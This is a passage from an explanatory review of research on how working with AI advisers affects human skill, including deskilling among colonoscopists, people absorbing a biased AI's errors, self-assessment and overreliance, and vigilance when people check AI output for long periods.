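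Tsipursky notes that no trial has randomly varied all these features against one another. Which step the AI takes over seems to matter most, because it explains why similar chatbots had opposite effects. But this conclusion comes from comparing trials that also differed in their students, subjects and tests.

### Do the effects fade?

Most of the trials that found harm tested people within minutes, so they can't show how long the harm lasts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiments. Irritation at losing the chatbot, or a sense that unaided work is suddenly slow, might disappear by the next morning. People who missed practice would still need to make it up. In the second fractions experiment, the control group had solved 11 problems whose answers the AI group could copy, and someone who had copied them could probably catch up in a quarter of an hour.

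The harm could also grow with time. In Roediger and Karpicke's study, students who only reread the passage remembered more after five minutes than students who practiced recalling it, but far less after a week. If copying from a chatbot is like rereading, a same-day test will underestimate how much students have lost.

The few trials with later tests suggest that both gains and losses can last for at least a short time. The Middlebury students kept about three quarters of their advantage for a week. The chess students who had the button were still behind some weeks after training ended.

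Longer use may have different effects from longer delays. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no reliable difference in learning between shorter and longer periods of AI use, or between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. But the chess students came to depend on the button gradually, so a trial that stopped after the first week would have shown only their early restraint.

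## Do skilled people gain or lose ability, and do people take on the AI's errors?

The schoolchildren and chess students in those trials were still learning a skill, but regular work with an AI adviser could also change the skill of a dermatologist with 20 years of experience. She might get worse at judging moles alone, which researchers call deskilling, because she does it less often or less carefully. She might get better because the adviser draws her attention to features she used to overlook. Or she might start making the adviser's mistakes herself, even when it is switched off. All three can happen to the same doctor, and her average accuracy without the AI would not show it.

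### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

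Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Late in 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The system was on some days and off others, so the researchers could see how the doctors worked without it once they were used to it.

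In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5, and only four doctors improved.

The centres chose the AI days at random, but this doesn't help with the main comparison, which is between two periods. No centre went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. The patients did change, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Adjusting for patients' age and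 sex made little difference to the result, but the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before the AI arrived. This is another reason for caution. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both fall, and the AI would still be adding about three points. If the patients were much the same, the doctors must have got so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. If so, they add, trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors working without it are below their usual standard.

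The fall was also concentrated in a few doctors. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why some doctors fell more than others, but it is a weaker explanation for the overall fall because the researchers didn't pick the doctors for their high scores.

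Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in three months, not many fewer than before, so they had plenty of practice. A change in attention seems more likely than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping. A doctor who has learned to wait for a marker on the screen may look less carefully when working without AI. Patients would be harmed either way, but doctors might break this habit much faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

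The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods. These are the adenomas most likely to become cancer. They were too rare for a precise comparison, but any loss of skill may have been mainly in detecting smaller growths.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

Most later studies have not found deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

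| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI help. After the AI was removed, neither group's performance differed reliably from its starting level. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase.

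The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range runs from a gain of about two percentage points to a loss of about five, and a five-point loss would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of ordinary experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after taking the AI away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Deskilling might therefore be real but temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to depend on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Also, if the Polish doctors were mainly missing small adenomas, a measure that ignores polyps under 5 millimetres could fail to detect the same problem.

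A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its doctors alternated between rooms with and without AI. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 colonoscopies at one hospital over three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. But doctors can improve for many reasons over three years. The researchers also matched patients in the two kinds of room on recorded characteristics, but the match was imperfect. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers explain that doctors would be unlikely to miss such large growths with or without AI, so the patients themselves probably differed.

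*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. There is also a little evidence of the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked at six newly trained doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on their own. The Polish result is a reason for hospitals to monitor their doctors' detection rates on days without AI, but they can't assume a loss of six points.

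### How much a lost skill matters

People who stop doing a task altogether probably forget how to do it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, not based on AI, for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The accountants had gone years without practice, while the Polish doctors had gone only a day or two.

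The harm from deskilling depends on how often people have to work without the tool. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for US veterans. Detection rates rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received an AI system, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. The study did not measure the doctors' unassisted skill. But the figures cover every colonoscopy at those facilities, including any done with the AI off, so they already reflect any harm from deskilling there.

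Suppose detection rises by five points when the AI is on and falls by six points when it is off, because doctors have become used to having it. Average detection would still rise unless the AI was off for more than about 45% of colonoscopies. A hospital where the system fails one day a month would gain a lot on average, but the patients examined that day would be worse off.

Some skills may also stop being necessary. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because a doctor who has to catch an AI's mistakes still needs to be able to recognise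 a polyp or a melanoma without its help.

### What customer support agents kept

The study of customer support agents described earlier gives the best evidence that people at work can keep what they learn from an AI. Agents could send, edit or ignore the AI's suggested replies. The AI's outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours.

During these outages, agents who had used the assistant for three months still handled chats faster than they had before they ever had it, which suggests they had not only been copying its suggestions. Agents who had used it for a month slowed to roughly their old speed. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

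The pattern over time is more convincing than the size of the effect. Compared with before agents had the assistant, chats were about 10–15% shorter when it was working and about 15–25% shorter during outages. Losing the assistant is very unlikely to have made agents faster, so the chats during outages were probably different in some way. The outage results also cover only speed, not whether the customer's problem was solved. And agents chose how many suggestions to follow, so those who followed more may have been quicker learners anyway.

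Once they had the assistant, the weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones. Tsipursky suggests that they learned because they could revise the assistant's suggestion, see how the customer reacted, and apply the lesson in the next chat.

The assistant didn't make the best agents more productive, and their customers were slightly less satisfied and slightly less likely to have their problem solved. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found something similar in a large randomised experiment on the online shopping platform Alibaba. An AI assistant helped weaker agents most, while top agents' service got worse, both in customers' ratings and in how often they resolved the problem. Both results show that experts can do worse when they follow an AI's suggestions. They aren't evidence of lost skill, because the agents still had the assistant.

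### Learning from chess and Go programs

An AI that is better than any human may be able to teach even the best experts. Go provided an early example. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and programs of similar strength later became available for anyone to study with. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

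The players were competing without a computer, so they had kept what they had learned. But the study compares one period with another, as the Polish one does, and a program's rating will favour players who have memorised a program's openings. The objection about ratings is weaker in Go than it would be in medicine, because Go programs are much stronger than people, and playing more like them is a good way to win.

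Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach such knowledge directly. They worked with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself and represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched for directions in these numbers that distinguished AlphaZero's chosen lines of play from weaker ones, and treated each direction as a candidate chess concept. They kept the candidates that a second program could learn from examples and that were rare in human games.

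Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and solved new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual puzzles. Still, the result suggests that even top players can pick up ideas from examples of a program's moves. Unlike most users of AI advisers, the grandmasters could play a move out on the board and see for themselves why it worked.

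### First guesses move toward the AI's

People with no special training also come to judge more like the AI they work with. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. They did this in three sessions and received feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's. Over time, the estimates they made before seeing the advice moved closer to the AI's, and their accuracy improved. They never deferred to the AI completely, and their final answers usually fell between their first estimate and the advice.

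This could have happened in two ways. People might have learned from the feedback how to rate companies, and ended up close to the AI without copying it because it was fairly accurate. Or they might have adopted the AI's way of rating, whether it was right or wrong.

We can tell whether someone has learned from feedback or absorbed the AI's pattern only when the AI is wrong, because when it is right, both bring the person's guesses closer to the truth. Suppose a company's true rating is 60 and the AI tends to rate companies of that kind at 75. Over time, someone who has learned from the feedback will guess closer to 60, while someone who has absorbed the AI's pattern will guess closer to 75.

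### Taking on the AI's mistakes

Experiments with deliberately flawed AIs show that people absorb the AI's errors. In 2023, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute gave people a simulated medical task with a clear rule for deciding whether a tissue sample showed a disease. People could do it well without help. Those given an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake made mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, and they continued to make the AI's mistake when they later worked without the AI.

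The result is striking because these people knew the rule and could see the sample, so they didn't need the AI. The medical trainees mentioned earlier, who repeated an AI's systematic error when they later worked alone, had a much harder task and less reason to doubt the advice.

Something similar may happen in clinics. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes a case study in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The researchers who reported the case believed the clinicians had guessed what the model was detecting and had started looking for it too.

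An AI can also amplify a slight human bias and pass it on to other people. In experiments published in 2024, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were on the whole more sad or more happy. The right answer was "sad" half the time, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. New participants, who had shown no bias at first, then worked with this AI and began answering "sad" about 56% of the time.

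The AI exaggerated the bias because a system that can't tell what a set of faces shows will match the most training answers by always choosing the more common one. A small lean in the training data can then become a large lean in the system's answers. If developers trained the next AI on the new participants' answers, the bias could grow again.

Glickman and Sharot also tested an accurate AI on a different task, and people who worked with it came to make more accurate judgements themselves. The AI influenced people in the same way in both cases, and whether this helped or harmed them depended on how accurate the AI was.

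### Can warnings prevent it?

Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether warnings stop people from taking on an AI's bias. In each of three experiments, people classified 60 tissue samples with a biased AI and then 25 more without it. The AI's mistakes were all of one kind, either missing the disease or finding it in healthy tissue.

In the first experiment, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The first two descriptions mean the same thing, but people who read about errors followed less of the wrong advice and took on less of the bias. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also reduced the bias people took on.

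The third experiment added a group that never had the AI. People with the AI who had read the warning did better than those who hadn't, but they still made more errors than the group that worked alone. For a task that people can already do well, leaving out a biased AI would protect them better than warning them about it. Whether the AI missed the disease or raised false alarms made no detectable difference.

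Other attempts have had less success. The warning that Peters and Scharlau tested hardly changed how often people accepted wrong advice. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song, who told people either that an AI was 80% accurate or that it had a 20% error rate. Both descriptions made people less likely to accept its recommendations than giving no information did, but their effects did not differ. The evidence that stressing errors helps therefore comes mainly from Vicente and Matute's first experiment, which had only 52 to 64 people in each group.

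One plausible reason for the difference is that the advice was easier to check in Vicente and Matute's study. Their participants had a clear rule, so anyone who looked at the sample again could see that the AI was wrong. Peters and Scharlau's warning gave people no such way to check. If this explanation is right, a warning would do little to help a dermatologist with a mole she couldn't confidently classify on her own.

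The 25 samples without the AI were the second part of the same task, so these experiments can't show whether the bias would last a month. The task was also invented, and participants had no prior experience of it. A doctor with 20 years of practice may be harder to influence, though the case study suggests that experience does not fully protect clinicians.

### Why the same learning helps and harms

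The customer support agents and the people with the biased AI were doing much the same thing. They saw an adviser's answers over and over, and their own answers became more like them. A simple formula shows why this can improve a person's judgement on some cases while damaging it on others. Let *k* be the share of the adviser's pattern that the person absorbs. For each kind of case:

new bias = (1 − k) × person's old bias + k × adviser's bias

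Suppose a dermatologist overestimates the chance of malignancy in raised moles by 10 percentage points, while the adviser overestimates it by only 2. On palms and soles, she has no bias, but the adviser underestimates the chance by 20 points. She absorbs half of the adviser's pattern, so *k* is 0.5.

| Kind of mole | Her old bias | Adviser's bias | Her new bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised moles | +10 | +2 | +6 |
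| Moles on palms and soles | 0 | −20 | −10 |

If four fifths of her moles are raised and the rest are on palms and soles, the average size of her bias falls from 8 points to 6.8. A test of her overall performance would show improvement, but not that she now underestimates the danger of moles she used to judge correctly.

Whether people gain or lose ability from AI advice depends on how good the AI is compared with them on each kind of case. This fits the customer support results, where weaker agents gained from following the assistant and the best agents got slightly worse. A doctor can also learn errors from an AI that is more accurate than she is overall, if it is less accurate on some kinds of case.

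Checking can stop a dermatologist from absorbing an AI adviser's errors along with its good advice. Suppose the AI has led her to underestimate the risk of moles on palms and soles. Laboratory results for these moles would show her the error, and her judgement could recover. But she gets results only for the moles she biopsies, and she will now biopsy fewer of these. An adviser that raised too many false alarms would do less lasting damage to her judgement, because each unnecessary biopsy would come back benign.

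Practice without the AI helps people keep skills they would otherwise lose through disuse, as the accountants lost theirs. But practice alone may not undo an error learned from the AI. Vicente and Matute's participants repeated the AI's mistake when working without it, and someone who unknowingly practises a mistake may only become more used to making it. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they also examined plenty of patients without AI. A clinic that sets aside days without AI would therefore do better to compare its doctors' judgements on those days with laboratory results, separately for each kind of case, than to count the hours of practice.

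## Can people judge how well they are doing with AI help?

A dermatologist who knows exactly how accurate her AI adviser is can still use it badly if she misjudges her own accuracy. When they disagree about a mole, she needs to weigh both to decide which of them is more likely to be right. Psychologists call people's judgement of their own knowledge and performance metacognition. AI can make this judgement harder, because a good result no longer shows how much of the work a person could have done alone.

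### How misjudging oneself misdirects reliance

Suppose a doctor is right about 60% of moles but believes she is right about 80%. She correctly believes that the adviser is right about 70%. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 46 of 100 moles, and the adviser will be right on 28 of those and the doctor on 18. Because she thinks she is the better judge, she keeps her own answer each time and gets 60 moles right. If she had known her true accuracy, she would have followed the adviser and got 70 right.

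The table shows what happens to different doctors who all know that the adviser is right 70% of the time.

| True accuracy | Believed accuracy | Choice when they disagree | Result | Result with accurate self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | Keeps own answer | 60% | 70% |
| 60% | 65% | Follows the adviser | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | Follows the adviser | 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 90% | Keeps own answer | 80% | 80% |

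Overconfidence leads to underreliance and underconfidence to overreliance, but only when the mistake changes who the doctor thinks is better.

Doctors also gain from knowing which of their answers to trust. Suppose a doctor correctly judges 90% of raised moles and 50% of flat ones, sees equal numbers of each, and has an adviser that correctly judges 70% of each kind. Overall, both are right 70% of the time. If she knows she is good at raised moles and poor at flat ones, she can follow the adviser only on the flat ones and get 80% right.

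*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether misplaced confidence goes with poor reliance on AI. In the study, 94 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, stated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction, and decided again. People whose confidence matched their accuracy less well showed more overreliance (a correlation of 0.34) and more underreliance (0.40). These correlations may partly reflect ability, because the scoring counted every wrong final answer as either overreliance or underreliance. But participants also made more final errors when they had first been sure but wrong, or unsure but right.

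### Who asks an AI for advice

Self-confidence also affects whether people consult an AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in generative AI. They could then ask to see a plan written by GPT-4 and use as much of it as they liked.

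Participants asked for the AI's plan 81% of the time. People one standard deviation more confident in AI had about five times the odds of asking, and people one standard deviation more confident in themselves had about a fifth of the odds. Confidence made much less difference to how closely people followed the plan once they had it. A standard deviation of either kind changed the similarity between their plan and the AI's by only 0.02 or 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. More than half of the plans people wrote after asking were very similar to the AI's.

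Participants who declined the AI's plan ended up more confident in themselves than those who asked for it, even after accounting for their initial confidence. They may have discovered that they could manage alone, or they may have been justifying their choice.

To test how advice affects confidence, the researchers ran a second experiment that randomly assigned 300 people to see the AI's plans or not. Seeing them raised confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The results don't show an average increase in people's confidence in themselves, although Colombatto and colleagues conclude that seeing the plans raised it. People who began unsure of themselves finished slightly more confident if they had seen the AI's plan, while people who began sure finished slightly less confident. When everyone later planned another event alone, those who had seen AI plans were no more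 confident in themselves than the others.

The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each AI plan. Participants who saw these plans included 18% of the removed steps in their own, compared with 25% for participants who worked alone. Yet the plans written with AI covered more of the steps in a model answer overall, 56% compared with 44%. Someone who judges a plan by how thorough it looks could therefore be more satisfied with the AI-assisted one and less likely to notice what it lacks.

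### Performance rises and overestimation remains

People can improve with AI and still greatly overestimate how well they did. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test. Those in the AI groups had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every problem. Participants then estimated how many problems they had got right. In the second experiment, the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates and added a group without AI.

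| Group | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The second experiment does not fully support the title of Aalto University's article about this research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, because people without AI overestimated their scores just as much. The claim is based mainly on the first experiment, where the comparison group came from an earlier study by other researchers and had overestimated less. The group recruited for the second experiment is a better comparison because it worked under the same conditions.

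The second experiment still gives some reason for concern, because people with AI underestimated their mistakes by a larger proportion than people without it. Those with AI thought they had made about three mistakes but actually made nearly seven, while those without it thought they had made about six but actually made ten.

AI also did not help people tell which of their answers were right. Fernandes and colleagues measured how often a person was more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. The average was 62% with AI and 61% without.

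Knowing more about AI may not help people judge how well they are doing. People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments. But they rated their own understanding, so people who generally overrate themselves may have overrated that too.

### Taking credit for the AI's part

Misjudging how well one does with AI help is a different error from taking credit for the AI's contribution. Suppose a dermatologist is right about 75% of moles alone and 88% with an AI adviser. If she thinks they get 95% right together, she will check too little. If she knows they get 88% right together but thinks she could get 85% alone, she may override good advice or see no need to practise.

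Before AI, the quality of finished work was a reasonable guide to a person's ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice with AI can now produce work that looks like an expert's, because the system supplies part of the competence. Research on internet searches suggests that people can confuse the system's competence with their own. In 2015, Matthew Fisher and colleagues found that people who had searched online for explanations rated their own knowledge more highly afterwards, even on unrelated topics.

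Fernandes and colleagues' data show little sign of this confusion. In the first experiment, participants estimated how many problems they would solve without AI. Their average estimate was 11.6 both before and after the task, so working with ChatGPT had not raised it. The estimate was too high, since people without AI in the earlier study had solved about 9.5. Participants also thought the AI had added about five points to their score, while the comparison with the earlier study suggests it added between three and four. They overestimated their joint score with the AI but didn't credit the extra points to themselves.

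Both experiments were short, and participants could hardly forget that they were using ChatGPT. A doctor who has spent several years picking up an adviser's way of judging may find it much harder to tell which ideas are her own.

### Why fluent answers feel like learning

Students often judge how much they have learned by how easily they can follow the material, but following a solution is easier than producing one. In 2005, Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork studied how people predict their own memory for pairs of words. When both words are in view, the second can seem an obvious partner for the first, so people overestimate their chance of recalling it later from the first word alone. Students are in much the same situation when they read a chatbot's solution, because each line makes sense as they read it, but on the exam they have to come up with the next line themselves.

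*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students may give high ratings to features that stop them learning, such as immediate answers. Effort can feel like failure even when it is useful. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant answers remove the signs of difficulty that would normally prompt people to check their understanding. The Turkish students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did not recognise that it had lowered their exam performance.

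### Do people notice how much they rely on AI?

People may also misjudge how much an AI has influenced them. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 Chinese undergraduates 24 problems in reasoning, reading data and judging whether claims were credible. All the students first answered alone. One group then simply reconsidered their answers, another consulted ChatGPT, and a third consulted ChatGPT and answered three questions before deciding: what their own reason for the answer was, which parts of ChatGPT's explanation had evidence behind them, and what would make them reject its recommendation.

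| Group | Final accuracy | Final confidence | Wrong AI advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 68% | not applicable |
| ChatGPT | 72% | 76% | 62% |
| ChatGPT with reflection questions | 75% | 72% | 40% |

ChatGPT was right about two thirds of the time in both groups that used it, so the reflection group's advice was no better. Without the reflection questions, ChatGPT raised confidence by about 8 points and accuracy by about 7, so on average most of the extra confidence was justified. However, the students had difficulty recognising which recommendations were wrong.

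The size of these effects is uncertain because some of Ren's figures are inconsistent with each other. Students who used ChatGPT without the questions reportedly gave the same final answer as ChatGPT on 59% of problems and accepted 62% of its wrong answers. If those figures are right, the students could have answered at most about 51% of the problems correctly, but their reported accuracy is 72%.

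Ren also compared how much students said they had relied on ChatGPT with how often their final answers matched its recommendations. The correlation was stronger in the reflection group (0.51) than in the other group (0.24). Ren concludes that the other group tended to underestimate its reliance, but a correlation can't establish this because it compares each student with the average student and would miss an error that everyone made equally. Students may also have given matching answers without being influenced by ChatGPT.

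Students without the reflection questions were also more likely to credit themselves for right answers and blame ChatGPT or the problem's difficulty for wrong ones. Some of the blame on ChatGPT may have been fair, since these students had accepted more wrong advice from it.

### Can people learn to judge themselves better?

Promising to pay people for accurate estimates did not remove the overestimation in Fernandes and colleagues' second experiment. Ma and colleagues tried three other methods with people making the income predictions alone. One group had to think of reasons their answer might be wrong, one could bet on their answers, and one learned after each answer whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been justified. Thinking of reasons and getting feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but people found thinking of reasons more demanding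 and liked it less.

When the researchers then tested self-confidence training with AI advice, it reduced underreliance and improved decisions, but did not reduce overreliance. This would make sense if most participants had been overconfident, because someone who learns to doubt their own answers will accept more advice, both good and bad.

In *Knowing About Knowing*, people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on the AI. A tutorial meant to correct people's self-assessment helped this group rely on the AI more appropriately, but it may have made reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves.

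People can also change how they use AI without becoming measurably better at judging how well they are doing. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. During practice, most could ask a chatbot for hints or complete answers. After each problem, some received feedback on how they had used the chatbot and what that meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help, and some had both the feedback and this scoring.

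| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | not applicable | 65% |
| Chatbot only | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot with both | 10% | 64% |

Chatbot users who received feedback asked for fewer complete answers and did better on the test than those who received none, though the evidence for both effects is fairly weak. Even with feedback, they did only about as well on the test as people who had never had the chatbot. The points made people use the chatbot less, but did not detectably reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores.

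Feedback seemed to work mainly by interrupting a habit. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without. But they became no better at predicting their test scores or at telling which of their test answers were right. Ren's reflection questions may have worked similarly. Students who answered them spent about 18 seconds longer on each problem, and thinking about the problem again may be why they rejected more wrong advice, even if they understood themselves no better.

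Maier and colleagues also found that people with less confidence in their ability to do fractions without AI asked for full answers more often. They did worse on the test too, so their doubts were partly justified. But learners who leave the work to a chatbot because they doubt their ability get less of the practice that could remove those doubts.

A clinic could help a dermatologist judge her own accuracy by recording her answer before the adviser's label appears and later showing her how often she and the adviser were each right. She would need many cases, because even after 100 moles with laboratory results, her measured accuracy would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. If she is right 60% of the time, 100 cases would usually be enough to show her that she is not right 80% of the time, but not enough to show reliably that an adviser with 70% accuracy is better than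 she is.

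## What happens to attention when people check AI output for long periods?

A dermatologist may understand the AI adviser's weaknesses and her own, but she still has to be paying attention when it makes a mistake. If she checks 200 labels in an afternoon and nearly all are right, she may look less carefully at the next one. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War and have found several reasons why people miss things. A remedy for one may not help with another.

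### Long watches and rare targets

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. Their detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. A telephone call partway through restored it. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement, and it can begin within five minutes on demanding tasks, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

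People miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like, as reviewers of AI output usually can, unlike people watching for a radar signal that fades. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

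Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which kept cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings also differed in other ways, though the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real.

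When targets are rare, people seem mainly to want more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications, and analysed people's ability to distinguish targets from other items separately from their willingness to report a target. When targets were rare, willingness fell by about 1.8 standard deviations, while ability did not reliably change. The larger studies found smaller shifts, so 1.8 is probably too high.

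Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. This is a problem for designers of AI assistance, because people need feedback to learn where an AI fails. If the AI is seldom wrong, people mostly see from the same feedback that there was no error to find.

Mind wandering may explain some of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a search task in which the target appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether people had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and adding target rarity to statistical models that already included mind wandering improved them little.

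The paper's title overstates the evidence. Experimenters can't assign people to let their minds wander, and one of the paper's analyses still found a direct effect of target rarity. Response times also suggest that something besides mind wandering was involved. When there was no target, people whose minds had wandered answered more slowly, but people in the group with rare targets answered faster. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much of the effect, but not all.

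People miss some targets because they answer too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people often realised they had done this, and caught the target when they could correct their last answer. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their answers did not remove the problem, so an "undo" button probably helps most when the error is obvious at a second glance.

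### Reliable automation and the operator who has to take over

People also stop checking a machine when they have other things to do. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. People whose system had constant reliability caught fewer of its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures efficiently.

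Psychologists use the term "complacency" for this reduced checking. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with simple practice. A dermatologist who checks labels between patients, phone calls and paperwork is therefore at more risk of complacency than single-task laboratory studies would suggest.

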